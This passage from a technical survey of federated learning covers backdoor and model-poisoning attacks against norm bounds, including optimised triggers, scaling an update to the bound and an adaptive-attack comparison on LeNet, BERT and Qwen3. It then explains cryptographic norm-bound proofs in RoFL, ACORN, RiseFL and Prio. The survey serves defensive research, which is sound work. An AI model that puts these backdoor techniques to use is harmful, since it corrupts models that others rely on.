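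Large networks can memorise individual rare examples. In an extreme case, despite the bound, the model learned in under 100 rounds to give the attacker's label to images of pure random noise. A model needs this ability to learn from genuine rare cases, so according to Lycklama and colleagues, a norm bound cannot stop such attacks without also damaging what the model learns about unusual but honest data. Adding noise or using other techniques that limit memorisation would probably help, but would make the model somewhat less accurate and fair.

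An attacker can also turn a common input into a rare one by altering it at the moment of attack, for instance by putting a sticker on an object. When Lycklama and colleagues added a small pixel pattern to the common targets, the backdoors that had failed began to work, and backdoor accuracy rose by more than 85% for the digits and 25% for the photographs.

Lycklama and colleagues reply that such an attacker must take part in round after round. In the digit task, the server picks 30 of 3,383 clients at random each round, so a given client is picked about once in 113 rounds. To average one malicious client per round, the attacker would need to control about 113 clients, or 3.3% of the total. Google's phone keyboard has roughly a billion installations, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, so even 1% would mean ten million phones.

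This argument does not apply to a consortium of ten hospitals that all take part in every round, because a single corrupted hospital then makes up 10% of the participants each time. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning unlikely in such groups, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. They may be right, but then the norm bound adds very little to the protection from contracts and maintenance.

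### Attacks and defences since 2025

Norm bounds rely on the assumption, stated in *MARS* (2025), that the best parameters for the backdoor lie far from the best parameters for the main task, and that a backdoor update must therefore be much longer than an honest one. Recent attacks do not need a long update.

Qin and colleagues considered an attacker who controls a single client and doesn't know the server's defences. The server picks 10% of clients per round, so the attacker expects to be picked only five times in 50 rounds. Before each attack, the attacker makes several copies of the current model and trains them on different parts of its own data at different learning rates, to imitate the differences among honest clients. It then adjusts the trigger, a pattern added to the image, until it misleads all the copies. Finally, the attacker trains on images that carry the trigger and the wrong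 label, and submits the result.

Because the attacker fits the trigger to models that have never learned the backdoor, the trigger already pushes those models towards the attacker's chosen output, and the malicious update needs to change the model less. Qin and colleagues claim success rates of 70–100% in most scenarios against 12 defences. That range covers all the defences together, so it does not show how well norm clipping in particular held up. Still, the result weakens the argument that attackers need to take part in many rounds.

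In *Hammer and Anvil* (2025), Fenaux, Wang and colleagues tested a norm bound. With one malicious client among 20 and the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the backdoor worked 90.5% of the time, compared with 99.6% without any defence. With eight malicious clients, it worked almost every time. They report that one malicious client was enough to plant the backdoor at any threshold that still let the model learn properly.

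They give their attacker an implausible amount of knowledge, including every honest update in the round, but their attack on the norm bound uses almost none of it. The attacker trains a backdoored model as usual and multiplies its update $u$ by $B/\|u\|_2$, so that its length equals the bound. The attacker only needs to know $B$, which any client that must prove the bound already knows.

This result may differ from the finding that a bound stops one attacker per round because the attacker's share is larger here, 5% instead of 2.5% or 3.3%. The type of backdoor is probably more important. The standard example in *Hammer and Anvil* is a trigger that makes the model assign any image to a chosen class, and in the earlier experiments, adding a trigger turned common inputs into rare ones. If the trigger explains the difference, the newer result confirms the older one and shows how little a bound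 helps against an attacker who can choose the trigger.

Fenaux and colleagues propose a second defence, in which the server combines the updates and then briefly retrains the model on a small clean dataset (2,000 images in their main example). Retraining removes weakly planted backdoors but leaves strongly planted ones. Bounds and outlier detection handle updates that are far from the honest average. An attacker can defeat either defence alone by aiming for the range it does not cover. When retraining was the only defence, a single malicious client's backdoor worked 87.5% of the time.

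The retraining step needs only the combined model, so a server could use it even when the updates are hidden. But the three combinations that withstood every attack tested pair retraining with methods that compare clients' updates with one another, so their success is not evidence that retraining plus a plain norm bound would be enough.

### Comparing acceptance rules against adaptive attacks

Su, Yao and colleagues published the most recent comparison in *OPFL* (September 2026). Their system re-runs a sample of training steps inside a protected computation and checks whether the client's gradient matches. They compared its acceptance rule with four rules from earlier systems, using an attacker who knows each rule and optimises against it.

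Each test started with an honest gradient $g$, to which the attacker added a vector $\delta$ of length $\beta\|g\|_2$, with the strength $\beta$ ranging from 0.01 to 10. The attacker searched for a $\delta$ that would turn a correct prediction into a wrong one while $g + \delta$ still passed the check. There were 200 tests per model. LeNet is a small image classifier. BERT and Qwen3 are language models with 110 million and 600 million parameters, and only a small set of added parameters was trainable in each.

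| Acceptance rule | LeNet | BERT | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 90.0% | 35.0% |
| L2 limit, from *RoFL* | 90.5% | 33.5% | 7.0% |
| L∞ limit, from *RoFL* | 99.5% | 37.5% | 32.0% |
| Limited distance from a reference gradient, from the system EIFFeL | 89.5% | 32.0% | 7.0% |
| Length estimated from random projections, from the system RiseFL | 98.0% | 34.5% | 12.4% |
| Re-running the step, from *OPFL* | 0% | 0% | 0% |

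Each figure is the highest success rate at any attack strength, so it doesn't show how differently the L2 limit performs against weak and strong attacks. On LeNet, the limit made no difference up to $\beta = 2$, where 90.0% of attacks succeeded with or without it. At $\beta = 10$, it reduced success from 100% to 37.0%. On BERT, it stopped every attack at $\beta = 5$, where 72.0% succeeded without it.

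The LeNet figure is due in large part to a loose limit. Su and colleagues set each limit at the largest value seen in the first 100 honest steps. At $\beta = 5$, the submitted gradient is at least four times as long as the honest one, since $\|g + \delta\|_2 \ge 5\|g\|_2 - \|g\|_2$. Because 90.5% of these attacks passed the check and succeeded, the limit must have been at least four times the honest length in at least 90.5% of the tests. A tighter limit would have stopped more attacks, but not all of them. At $\beta = 0.5$, the submitted gradient is at most 1.5 times as long as the honest one, and 29.5% of the attacks still succeeded.

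These success rates also do not measure damage to a federated model. Su and colleagues tested the acceptance rules without the cryptographic protocols. They counted an attack as a success if it flipped one prediction after a single gradient, which is much less than planting a lasting backdoor. They also applied the attacker's gradient directly to the saved model, without averaging it with other clients' gradients. A norm bound works by ensuring that averaging dilutes each update, so this setup leaves out most of its benefit.

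The zeros for re-running the step also call for caution, because the verifier re-ran every attacked step in these tests, whereas the full system checks only a sample. The system also accepts a client that trains faithfully on poisoned data.

### What defenders claim for a bound

Designers of norm-bound proofs generally make weaker claims than the ones their critics attack. In *PINE* (2023), Rothblum, Omri and colleagues state that no method can completely prevent model poisoning, and that an L2 bound limits the impact of adversarial clients. Lycklama and colleagues likewise say that a bound is no panacea. They defend it because it prevents the easiest severe attack, in which one client replaces the model in one round, even when the attacker knows the threshold.

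The evidence supports this narrower claim, since none of the attacks above lets a single client overwrite the model in one round under a well-chosen bound. But the experiments with rare inputs and optimised triggers show that a patient attacker can often plant a backdoor without doing so, so a designer who fears backdoors more than sabotage needs another defence besides a bound.

Even the narrower claim holds only if the proof enforces the exact bound. Rothblum and colleagues point out that one earlier protocol, which checks the length only approximately, might accept vectors 50 times as long as the target bound. In the round of 100 clients with a bound of 2, an attacker could then submit a vector of length 100 and shift the average by 1, just as it could without a bound.

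## Proving a norm bound to a single server

A server that receives only masked updates must verify that the vector in each client's commitment has a small norm and that the client masked that same vector. RoFL, ACORN-detect and RiseFL all let a single server verify both. RoFL commits to every coordinate separately, ACORN-detect commits to the whole vector at once, and RiseFL checks random combinations of the coordinates.

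### A commitment for every coordinate

In RoFL, Lycklama and colleagues use the commitment itself as the masked update, so the client never has to show that the two match. For a coordinate $w$ with total mask $r$, the client sends the pair

$$(g^{w} h^{r},\; g^{r}),$$

known as an ElGamal commitment. Its first part is a Pedersen commitment to $w$, with the mask as the random number. In the masking example from the first section, A's masks on the first coordinate add up to $17 + 88 = 105$, which is 4 modulo 101. B's add up to 23 and C's to 74:

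| Client | First coordinate | Mask | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | $(g^{3}h^{4},\ g^{4})$ |
| B | 1 | 23 | $(g^{1}h^{23},\ g^{23})$ |
| C | 100 | 74 | $(g^{100}h^{74},\ g^{74})$ |
| Product | 3 | 0 | $(g^{3},\ 1)$ |

The server now has $g^3$ and must find the 3. Finding an exponent is normally infeasible, but sums of honest updates are small enough to search for. With 262,000 coordinates, the search took 0.39 seconds. In the full protocol, each client also adds a mask of its own, so the masks add up to a nonzero number, which the remaining clients help the server recover.

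The second part of each pair protects against false masks. With ordinary masking, C could commit to its honest $-1$ but mask it with 80 instead of 74. The total would be 9 instead of 3 and decode to 0.9 instead of 0.3, although every committed number was in range. In RoFL the second parts would multiply to $g^{107} = g^{6}$ instead of 1, so the server would abandon the round and restart with other clients. It can't tell whose mask was wrong. A proof that each client had derived its mask correctly would avoid this, but it would have to cover key agreements and long pseudorandom expansions, which Lycklama and colleagues judge would take far too much computation.

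Each client also proves that the two parts of every pair contain the same $r$, and that every coordinate lies in the agreed range. For the ranges RoFL uses Bulletproofs, a proof system that needs no trusted setup and works directly on Pedersen commitments. It merges the range proofs for $d$ coordinates of $b$ binary digits each into a single proof of

$$2(\log_2 b + \log_2 d) + 4$$

group elements. For 262,144 coordinates of 8 digits, that makes 46 elements, or about 1.5 KB. The rest of the message is much larger. Every coordinate takes 64 bytes for its pair and another 128 for the proof that both parts use the same mask. The total is 51 MB, 48 times the size of the plain update.

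A general-purpose SNARK would shrink the proof but slow down the client. Lycklama and colleagues compared RoFL with the SNARK Groth16 on 8,192 coordinates. Groth16's proof was 0.2 KB, compared with roughly 1 MB for RoFL's, but the client needed 610 seconds to produce it instead of 5.5. Groth16 also needs a trusted setup.

### Squares and wrap-around

For an L2 bound, let $K_j = g^{w_j}h^{r_j}$ be the commitment to coordinate $j$. The client publishes a second commitment $K'_j = g^{w_j^2}h^{r'_j}$ and proves that it contains the square, using the identity

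$$K'_j = K_j^{\,w_j}\, h^{\,r'_j - w_j r_j}.$$

The client shows that it can get from $K_j$ to $K'_j$ by raising $K_j$ to the number that $K_j$ commits to. The server multiplies all the $K'_j$ together to get a commitment to the squared length, and the client proves that the squared length is below $B^2$.

These steps are not enough, because all the arithmetic is modular. Suppose the length limit is 0.5. Scaling by 10 makes it 5, so the squared length may not exceed 25. A client submits the encoded vector $(10, 1)$, which stands for $(1.0, 0.1)$ and is about twice as long as allowed. Its squared length is $10^2 + 1^2 = 101$, which is 0 modulo 101, so the client can give a valid proof that its update has length 0.

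Bounding each coordinate as well prevents this. If every coordinate must lie between $-5$ and $5$, the client cannot produce a range proof for the 10. The squares of two coordinates in that range sum to at most 50, which is too small to wrap around. The extra check does not restrict honest clients, since any coordinate outside this range would already break the L2 bound. In a real system, the squares of 262,144 coordinates of 8 bits each sum to less than $2^{34}$, while the modulus is above $2^{250}$.

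With a modulus that large, a cheating client needs an enormous coordinate to make the squared length wrap around, and that coordinate would spoil the decoded total. Two colluding clients can avoid spoiling the total by choosing the same harmful values for the other coordinates, then setting the last coordinate to $H$ in one update and $-H$ in the other. Both updates have the same squared length and $H$ cancels in the decoded total, but the coordinate check stops this attack too.

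On a machine with 16 virtual processors, a client took 154 seconds to prove an L∞ bound on 262,000 coordinates and 157 seconds to prove an L2 bound. With two virtual processors, these times rose to 477 and 514 seconds. The server took about 20 seconds per client. The upload for an L2 bound was 75 MB because of the commitments to squares.

### Checking a random subset

Range proofs take up most of the client's time, so RoFL offers a shortcut for L∞ bounds. After the clients have sent their commitments, the server picks some of the coordinates at random and asks for range proofs on those only. If $v$ of the $d$ coordinates break the bound and the server checks $c$ of them, it misses every violation with probability

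$$\frac{\binom{d-v}{c}}{\binom{d}{c}} \approx \left(1 - \frac{c}{d}\right)^{v}.$$

With ten coordinates, two violations and four checks, the chance of missing both violations is $70/210$, or one third. The chance can be made much smaller for larger vectors. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a successful attack must break the bound in at least 0.5% of coordinates, and accept a one-in-100-million chance of missing it. For 262,144 coordinates, 0.5% is about 1,311 violations, and the server must check only about 3,650 coordinates, or 1.4%. For a model with 19,000 parameters it must check about 3,340, or 18%, so the shortcut helps large models most. At 262,000 coordinates, the shortcut reduced the client's time from 154 seconds to 9 and the server's time per client from 19 seconds to 3.

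To test the 0.5% assumption, they built an attacker who scales up only the largest coordinates of a malicious update and clips the rest to the bound. On photographs, the backdoor always worked when the attacker scaled at least 10% of the coordinates, worked less than half the time at 5%, and never worked at 2% or below. On digits, the attacker also needed more than 2%. They concede that an attack through very few coordinates is conceivable but think it would have to be extremely sophisticated.

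That may be true of backdoors, but it is doubtful for sabotage. The last layer of a classifier usually has one bias per class, and a client that makes one of them large enough will make the model give the same answer to every input. If the server checks 1.4% of coordinates, a client with one oversized coordinate escapes detection 98.6% of the time, and a client with 100 of them still escapes about a quarter of the time. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) makes the same objection to another system that checks a random subset, arguing that a large change to one or a few entries can corrupt a model.

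The server has to choose the subset itself, after the client has sent its commitments. If the client instead derived the subset from a hash of its commitments, to save a message, it could keep changing the random numbers in them until the subset missed its bad coordinates. With 100 bad coordinates, it would need about four attempts.

The shortcut does not work for L2 bounds, because one unchecked coordinate can make the sum of squares wrap around, and the rest of the vector can then be anything. RoFL instead shrinks the update before the proof. The server fixes a random linear map from a small space into the space of all parameters, and clients train only a vector in the small space. The map preserves length, so a bound on the small vector is also a bound on the full update. For an image classifier with 273,000 parameters, clients trained 40,000 numbers. A round took 208 seconds instead of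 an estimated 2,250, but accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

The server can also postpone its checks. It already has the sum when the proofs arrive, so it can send out the new model, verify the proofs while clients train, and return to the old model if a proof fails. This made training the same classifier 39% faster. But the server must finish checking the old proofs before it helps unmask the next sum, because a malicious client may have replaced the model with one designed to extract training data from the next round's updates.

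### One commitment for the whole vector

RoFL's merged range proof takes up only 1.5 KB of its 51 MB upload. Nearly everything else consists of group elements that belong to individual coordinates. ACORN-detect removes them:

1. The client commits to its entire update $x$ with one group element and to its entire mask vector $s$ with another. Together they take 64 bytes, however long the vectors are.
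2. It packs several coordinates into each large number, adds the mask and sends the result $y$.
3. It proves that every coordinate of $x$ is in range, that $x$ obeys the L2 bound if there is one, and that $y$ is the sum of the committed mask and the packed, committed update.
4. All clients jointly prove that their masks add up to the total the server has recovered.

The packing works like writing several short numbers side by side. With two decimal digits per coordinate, starting from the right, $(3, 1, 2)$ becomes 20103 and another client's $(5, 4, 1)$ becomes 10405. Their sum, 30508, unpacks to $(8, 5, 3)$. If the first client used 250 in place of 3, its number would be 20350, which unpacks to $(50, 3, 2)$ because the excess carries into the next coordinate. The range proof therefore also ensures that the server can unpack the sum correctly.

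With 16-bit coordinates and 500 clients, each sum needs up to 25 bits, so ten sums fit in a number of just over 250 bits. A packed coordinate takes 3.2 bytes on average, compared with 192 bytes in RoFL. RoFL cannot pack coordinates this way because it proves the range of each one on a separate commitment.

### Ranges from sums of squares

ACORN proves ranges without splitting numbers into binary digits. A whole number $x$ lies between 0 and $t-1$ exactly when $x(t-1-x)$ is not negative. Four times this product plus one leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and every positive whole number of that kind is a sum of three squares. The client finds three such numbers $u$, $v$ and $w$ and proves that

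$$(2x - t + 1)^2 + u^2 + v^2 + w^2 = 1 + (t-1)^2.$$

For example, let $t = 4$, so that coordinates may be 0, 1, 2 or 3. For $x = 1$ the equation becomes $1 + u^2 + v^2 + w^2 = 10$, which holds with $u = 2$, $v = 2$ and $w = 1$. For $x = 5$ the first square is 49, so the sum cannot equal 10, because the other squares are never negative.

Modular arithmetic again lets the client cheat. With $u = 7$, $v = 3$ and $w = 2$, the left side is $49 + 49 + 9 + 4 = 111$, which is 10 modulo 101. The client must therefore also prove that each of the four numbers being squared is smaller than half the square root of the modulus, which is about 5 here. The squares of four such numbers add up to less than 101, so the sum cannot wrap around. The false proof fails this check because it uses two 7s.

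This second bound can be very loose. For 262,144 coordinates of 16 bits, honest clients' numbers stay below about $2^{16}$, and wrap-around only becomes possible near $2^{124}$. Bell and colleagues can therefore use an approximate test based on random combinations of the numbers. The test may let a cheating client exceed the bound by a factor of about 2.6 million, but this is harmless because the equation with the squares still enforces the exact range.

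The client proves an L2 bound in a similar way. It shows that $B^2$ minus the update's squared length is a sum of four integer squares, which is possible exactly when the difference is a non-negative integer. For example, A's encoded update $(3, -1)$ has squared length 10. If $B = 5$, the difference is $25 - 10 = 15 = 3^2 + 2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2$. An approximate test again rules out wrap-around.

### A proof that halves at every step

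To keep the proof short, the client combines the equations, one for each coordinate, into a single equation. The server first picks a random number $\sigma$, and the client multiplies the equations by $1, \sigma, \sigma^2$ and so on and adds them up. If any equation is false, the total is almost certainly false too. The client then only has to prove that two long vectors have a certain inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

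Bulletproofs proves such a claim by folding both vectors in half repeatedly. Split $x$ into halves $x_L$ and $x_R$, and $y$ into $y_L$ and $y_R$. The client commits to the cross terms $\langle x_L, y_R\rangle$ and $\langle x_R, y_L\rangle$, receives a random challenge $e$, and forms

$$x' = x_L + e\,x_R, \qquad y' = y_L + e^{-1} y_R.$$

The new inner product follows from the old one and the cross terms:

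$$\langle x', y'\rangle = \langle x, y\rangle + e^{-1}\langle x_L, y_R\rangle + e\,\langle x_R, y_L\rangle.$$

Suppose arithmetic is modulo 101, and $x = (3, 1)$ and $y = (2, 5)$, with inner product 11 and cross terms 15 and 2. If $e = 2$, then $e^{-1} = 51$, because $2 \times 51 = 102 \equiv 1$. The vectors fold to $3 + 2 \times 1 = 5$ and $2 + 51 \times 5 = 257 \equiv 55$. Their product is $275 \equiv 73$, which matches $11 + 51 \times 15 + 2 \times 2 = 780 \equiv 73$. A client that claimed an inner product of 12 would fail this check.

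Each fold adds two group elements to the proof. For 262,144 coordinates, the vectors in ACORN's range proof have about 2.1 million entries, because the client needs the extra squares and commits to everything twice. Twenty-one folds reduce them to one entry, and the whole proof contains about 46 group elements. In practice the client computes each challenge with a hash.

### Matching the masked vector to the commitments

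Because packing and masking are both linear, the client can link the masked vector $y$ to its commitments to $s$ and $x$ by proving that $y$ equals $s$ plus the packed $x$. The server already has $y$, so this adds one more set of equations to the inner product. With ordinary pseudorandom masks, it adds almost no work. Bell and colleagues also designed a faster way to generate masks, based on lattice cryptography, but it introduces noise terms that the client must prove are small. For 65,536 coordinates, proving took 26 seconds with the lattice masks and 19 seconds with the ordinary ones.

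As in RoFL, C could still commit to a false mask and use it consistently. The server multiplies the clients' mask commitments and divides by $g$ raised to the mask total it has recovered. If the masks add up correctly, only a power of $h$ is left, whose exponent is the sum of the clients' random numbers. Each client knows its own number but not the sum.

The clients then jointly run the proof of knowledge from the first section. Each sends an opening message for its own random number and answers the same challenge, and the server adds the answers. If the masks are wrong, a power of $g$ is left over and the answers fail the check.

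The server has to choose this challenge. Deriving it from a hash would require every client to see all the other clients' messages, and sending them to everyone would take too much bandwidth. A dishonest server might adapt the challenge to the opening messages to learn something, so the server must commit to the challenge before it sees them. The clients check the challenge against that commitment before they answer.

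If any proof fails, the server abandons the round, so one malicious client can block an ACORN-detect round. (A costlier variant, ACORN-robust, removes cheating clients and continues.)

### Why the upload shrinks

Bell and colleagues report that validation adds roughly 10% to the communication required for secure aggregation. Most of their measurements are lower. With 1,000 clients and 262,144 coordinates, a client sends 1,032 KB with validation and 1,030 KB without. In four complete training tasks, the overhead was between 1% and 5%.

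For the same 262,144 coordinates, RoFL needs more than 51 MB. EIFFeL, another earlier system, has clients check one another's updates. Each client splits every coordinate into pieces for the other clients, and the traffic grows with the square of the number of clients. With 100 clients and only 10,000 coordinates, each client sends 94 MB, compared with 47 KB in ACORN-detect.

The method mainly reduces bandwidth. A client still needed 76 seconds on one laptop thread to mask, commit to and prove the range of 262,144 coordinates of 16 bits each. The server's work fell much further because it can check many clients' proofs in one batch. It verified the proofs of 500 clients in 131 seconds, or about a quarter of a second per client.

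ACORN also needs several exchanges per round, which phones with poor connections may not complete. *OPA* (Karthikeyan and Polychroniadou, 2024) lets each client send a single message per round, with help from a small committee of other clients. The paper also describes lattice-based proofs for checking the inputs.

### Random projections

RiseFL, described in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), makes proving faster by estimating the length of an update $u$ from its inner products with random vectors instead of checking individual coordinates. If the entries of $a$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then $\langle a, u\rangle$ is also normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance $\|u\|_2^2$. The squared inner product therefore equals the squared length of $u$ on average.

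For example, $u = (3, 4)$ has squared length 25. With $a_1 = (0.6, -1.1)$ the projection is $-2.6$ and its square is 6.76. With $a_2 = (1.3, 0.8)$ the projection is 7.1 and its square is 50.41. The average of the two squares is 28.6, which is close to 25, but the individual values vary a lot. RiseFL uses $k = 1{,}000$ projections and accepts the update if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} \langle a_t, u\rangle^2 \le \gamma B^2$$

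for a suitable constant $\gamma$. The client has to prove statements about 1,000 numbers, even if the model has a million parameters.

The client must commit to $u$ before it learns the random vectors. Otherwise it could choose an update orthogonal to all of them. For a model with 10,000 parameters and 1,000 projections, such updates form a 9,000-dimensional space and can have arbitrarily large norms.

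A round proceeds as follows:

1. The client draws one random number $r$ and commits to each coordinate as $y_l = g^{u_l} w_l^{r}$, with a different public base $w_l$ for each. It also splits $r$ into pieces and gives one to each of the other clients.
2. For each random vector $a_t$, the server computes $h_t = w_1^{a_{t1}} \cdots w_d^{a_{td}}$. The same values serve all clients. Each client checks them, because a dishonest server could use false ones to learn about the update.
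3. The client commits to each projection as $g^{\langle a_t, u\rangle} h_t^{r}$.
4. It proves that each projection lies in a fixed range, commits to the squares and proves them correct, and proves that their sum does not exceed the limit.
5. The server checks these proofs and also checks that the committed projections match the committed update.
6. The clients add up their pieces of $r$ for all accepted updates. The server recovers the total, removes it from the product of the commitments, and finds the sum of the updates by searching for small exponents, as in RoFL.

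The check in step 5 works because the server can compute a commitment to the projection from the commitments to the coordinates. For A's encoded update $(3, -1)$ and $a = (2, 1)$,

$$y_1^{2}\, y_2 = g^{2 \cdot 3 - 1}\,(w_1^{2} w_2)^{r} = g^{5} h^{r},$$

where $h = w_1^2 w_2$. The server checks all 1,000 projections at once by combining them with random weights, so it doesn't have to repeat this calculation over all coordinates for every projection.

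The range proof in step 4 prevents wrap-around when the client squares the projections. Together with the random vectors, it also catches coordinates chosen to exploit the modulus. For example, 51 behaves like one half modulo 101. If the random entry for that coordinate is 4, the product is $204$, which reduces to 2 and is small enough to pass. If the entry is 5, the product is $255$, which reduces to 53 and represents $-48$. Any odd entry exposes the coordinate, so the client would escape detection only if all 1,000 random entries were even.

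RiseFL also assumes that malicious clients are in the minority, which the other two systems' checks do not require. RiseFL needs this because the honest clients have to recover the total of the random numbers. If the server colluded with a majority, it could reconstruct an honest client's $r$ and read its update.

### How much tolerance honest clients need

For an update of length exactly $B$, each squared projection has mean $B^2$ and variance $2B^4$. The sum of 1,000 independent squared projections has mean $1{,}000B^2$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2{,}000}\,B^2$, or about $45B^2$. The sum divided by $B^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with 1,000 degrees of freedom.

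If the limit were $1{,}000B^2$, about half of the honest clients with updates of length $B$ would fail. A limit three standard deviations higher, at about $1{,}134B^2$, would still reject roughly one in 500 of them, which would regularly produce false accusations in a system that runs thousands of rounds with many clients. Zhu and colleagues suggest a failure probability of $2^{-128}$, about as unlikely as someone breaking the client's encryption. This requires a limit of about $1{,}700B^2$, nearly 16 standard deviations above the mean.

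An attacker can use this tolerance. An update of length $cB$ has an average sum of $1{,}000c^2B^2$, which reaches the limit when $c = \sqrt{1.7}$, or about 1.3. The chi-square distribution gives the chance of passing at other lengths:

| Length of the update | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| $1.2B$ | over 99.9% |
| $1.25B$ | about 97% |
| $1.3B$ | about 57% |
| $1.35B$ | about 7% |
| $1.4B$ | about 0.1% |
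| $1.5B$ | about 1 in 700 million |

The cryptography also requires the random vectors to have whole-number entries, so the tolerance must be slightly larger. The designer can make this increase arbitrarily small by using a finer scale.

A leeway of 20–30% is modest. In a round of 100 clients with a bound of 2, one attacker could shift the average by about 0.026 instead of 0.02. The server can compensate by lowering $B$ by about a quarter, although honest clients then clip more. If it instead accepts a higher failure probability, such as one in a million for honest updates at the bound, the limit drops to about $1{,}227B^2$ and the leeway to 11%. Using 4,000 projections and keeping the failure probability at $2^{-128}$ would reduce the leeway to 15%, but the client would have four times as many projections to prove.

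### Measured speed-ups

Zhu and colleagues report that a RiseFL client computes up to 28 times faster than an ACORN client, 53 times faster than a RoFL client and 164 times faster than an EIFFeL client. These figures come from a model with 100,000 parameters, 1,000 projections and 100 clients, measured on a laptop processor. The advantage depends heavily on the size of the model:

| Parameters | Client time: RoFL | ACORN | RiseFL | Upload: RoFL | ACORN | RiseFL |
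|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 s | 2.6 s | 1.6 s | 0.37 MB | 0.004 MB | 0.44 MB |
| 10,000 | 46.9 s | 25.3 s | 2.3 s | 3.66 MB | 0.03 MB | 0.71 MB |
| 100,000 | 502 s | 261 s | 9.3 s | 36.6 MB | 0.3 MB | 3.5 MB |
| 1,000,000 | out of memory | out of memory | 79.3 s | – | – | 30.9 MB |

With 1,000 parameters, there are as many projections as coordinates, so RiseFL saves little. With 100,000, RiseFL produces the proof in 4.5 seconds, compared with 253 seconds for ACORN. But RiseFL goes back to using one commitment per coordinate, which makes its upload about 12 times as large as ACORN's.

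The comparison with ACORN probably overstates the difference. The 261 seconds come from tests by Zhu and colleagues, whereas Bell and colleagues needed 76 seconds for 262,144 coordinates, or about 29 seconds per 100,000. Bell's team used a newer laptop and processor instructions that speed up this arithmetic, and the settings may have differed in other ways. Still, RiseFL's speed advantage over their implementation could be closer to threefold than 28-fold.

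The gap is even wider on the server. Zhu and colleagues measured 5,087 seconds to verify 100 ACORN clients with 100,000 parameters each, while Bell and colleagues verified five times as many clients with longer updates in 131 seconds. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues' formula for ACORN's computation includes a separate check for each client, whereas Bell and colleagues batch the checks. RiseFL's own server took 219 seconds for 100 clients, so the evidence does not show that it beats a well-implemented ACORN server.

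## Checking updates that are split between servers

A second server makes validation much more efficient, provided that the two servers do not collude. Each client splits its update into two vectors that look random on their own and sends one to each server. The servers can then check the update with ordinary modular arithmetic, without needing a group element for every coordinate. If the servers collude, they can add each client's two vectors and read its update.

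### Additive secret sharing

To share a number $x$ modulo 101, the client picks a random number $s$, sends $s$ to server 1 and sends $x - s$ to server 2. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Here are the three honest updates from the first section, encoded as before:

| Client | Encoded update | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 100) | (57, 12) | (47, 88) |
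| B | (1, 2) | (20, 95) | (82, 8) |
| C | (100, 2) | (66, 40) | (34, 63) |
| Sum modulo 101 | (3, 3) | (42, 46) | (62, 58) |

Each server adds its own column and publishes only the total. Because the order of addition does not matter, the two totals add up to $(104, 104)$, which is $(3, 3)$ modulo 101. With more than two servers, the client splits $x$ into more pieces, and the update stays hidden as long as one server keeps its piece secret.

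Clients don't need to agree on masks with one another, and if a client drops out before sending anything, the servers have nothing to repair. They only have to agree on which clients' shares to include. A client can also save bandwidth by sending one server a short seed, which the server expands into its full share.

As with masking, C can share $(61, 30)$ in place of $(100, 2)$ without either server noticing.

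### Prio's proof on shared data

The servers can check any linear claim about shared numbers by themselves. To test whether $x + 2y = 7$, each server computes $x + 2y$ on its own shares, and they check whether the results add up to 7 modulo 101. Products are harder because they include cross terms that neither server can compute alone. For example, A's first coordinate is 3, with shares 57 and 47. The squares of these shares add up to 4 modulo 101 instead of 9, because the cross term $2 \times 57 \times 47$ is missing.

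The client knows both shares, so it can do the multiplications itself and prove them correct. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) introduced such a proof for collecting statistics and reported that it was a hundred times faster than conventional zero-knowledge techniques. The example below follows a simpler version that Boneh, Boyle and colleagues published in 2019.

Suppose client B wants to prove that its first coordinate, 1, lies between 0 and 3. It shares the binary digits $d_1 = 1$ and $d_2 = 0$. The servers check the linear claim $d_1 + 2d_2 = x$ themselves, but B must prove that each digit is 0 or 1, which means that $d(d-1) = 0$:

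1. B picks a random number, say 40, and shares it too. It then finds the polynomial $f$ of degree 2 with $f(0) = 40$, $f(1) = d_1$ and $f(2) = d_2$. Modulo 101, this is $f(t) = 19t^2 + 43t + 40$.
2. B computes the proof polynomial $h(t) = f(t)\,(f(t) - 1) = 58t^4 + 18t^3 + 17t^2 + 64t + 45$ and shares its five coefficients.
3. The servers check that $h(1)$ and $h(2)$ are both 0. They need only one comparison if they combine the two values with a random weight.
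4. The servers pick a random point $r$ other than 1 and 2, say 5. They compute their shares of $f(5)$ and $h(5)$, exchange them, and check that $h(5) = f(5)\,(f(5)-1)$.

Every value the servers need is a linear combination of numbers they hold in shared form. For instance, $f(5) = 6 \times 40 - 15 d_1 + 10 d_2$, with all arithmetic modulo 101. If server 1 holds the shares 90, 30 and 10 of 40, $d_1$ and $d_2$, it gets 89. Server 2 holds 51, 72 and 91 and gets 35. The two results add up to $f(5) = 23$, and $23 \times 22 = 506 \equiv 1$, which equals $h(5)$.

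The servers learn nothing about the digits from the 23. B chose the 40 at random, so $f(5)$ is equally likely to be any number, whatever the digits are. Seeing $h(5)$ reveals nothing more, since it can be computed from $f(5)$. The servers must avoid $r = 1$ and $r = 2$ because $f(1)$ and $f(2)$ are the digits.

Now suppose C shares 61 as its first "digit". If it computes $h$ honestly, then $h(1) = 61 \times 60$, which is not 0 modulo 101, so C fails step 3 unless the random weight hides the error. To pass step 3, C must send a different polynomial that is 0 at both points. Then the difference $h(t) - f(t)(f(t)-1)$ is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 4, so it is zero at no more than four points. C passes step 4 only if the servers pick one of those points, which happens with probability at most $4/99$.

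For a million digits, the degree is about two million, so with a modulus near $2^{64}$ the chance of choosing such a point is about one in nine trillion. The argument fails if C knows $r$ before fixing $h$, because C could then choose a false $h$ that agrees with $f(t)(f(t)-1)$ at $r$.

The proof polynomial for $n$ digits has $2n + 1$ coefficients, which would triple the data. The 2019 version avoids this by replacing one polynomial through a million points with about a thousand polynomials through a thousand points each. The client then proves one statement about the sum of their products. According to Rothblum and colleagues, the proof contains $4\sqrt{n} + 1$ numbers, or about 4,000 for a million values.

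### The cost of binary digits

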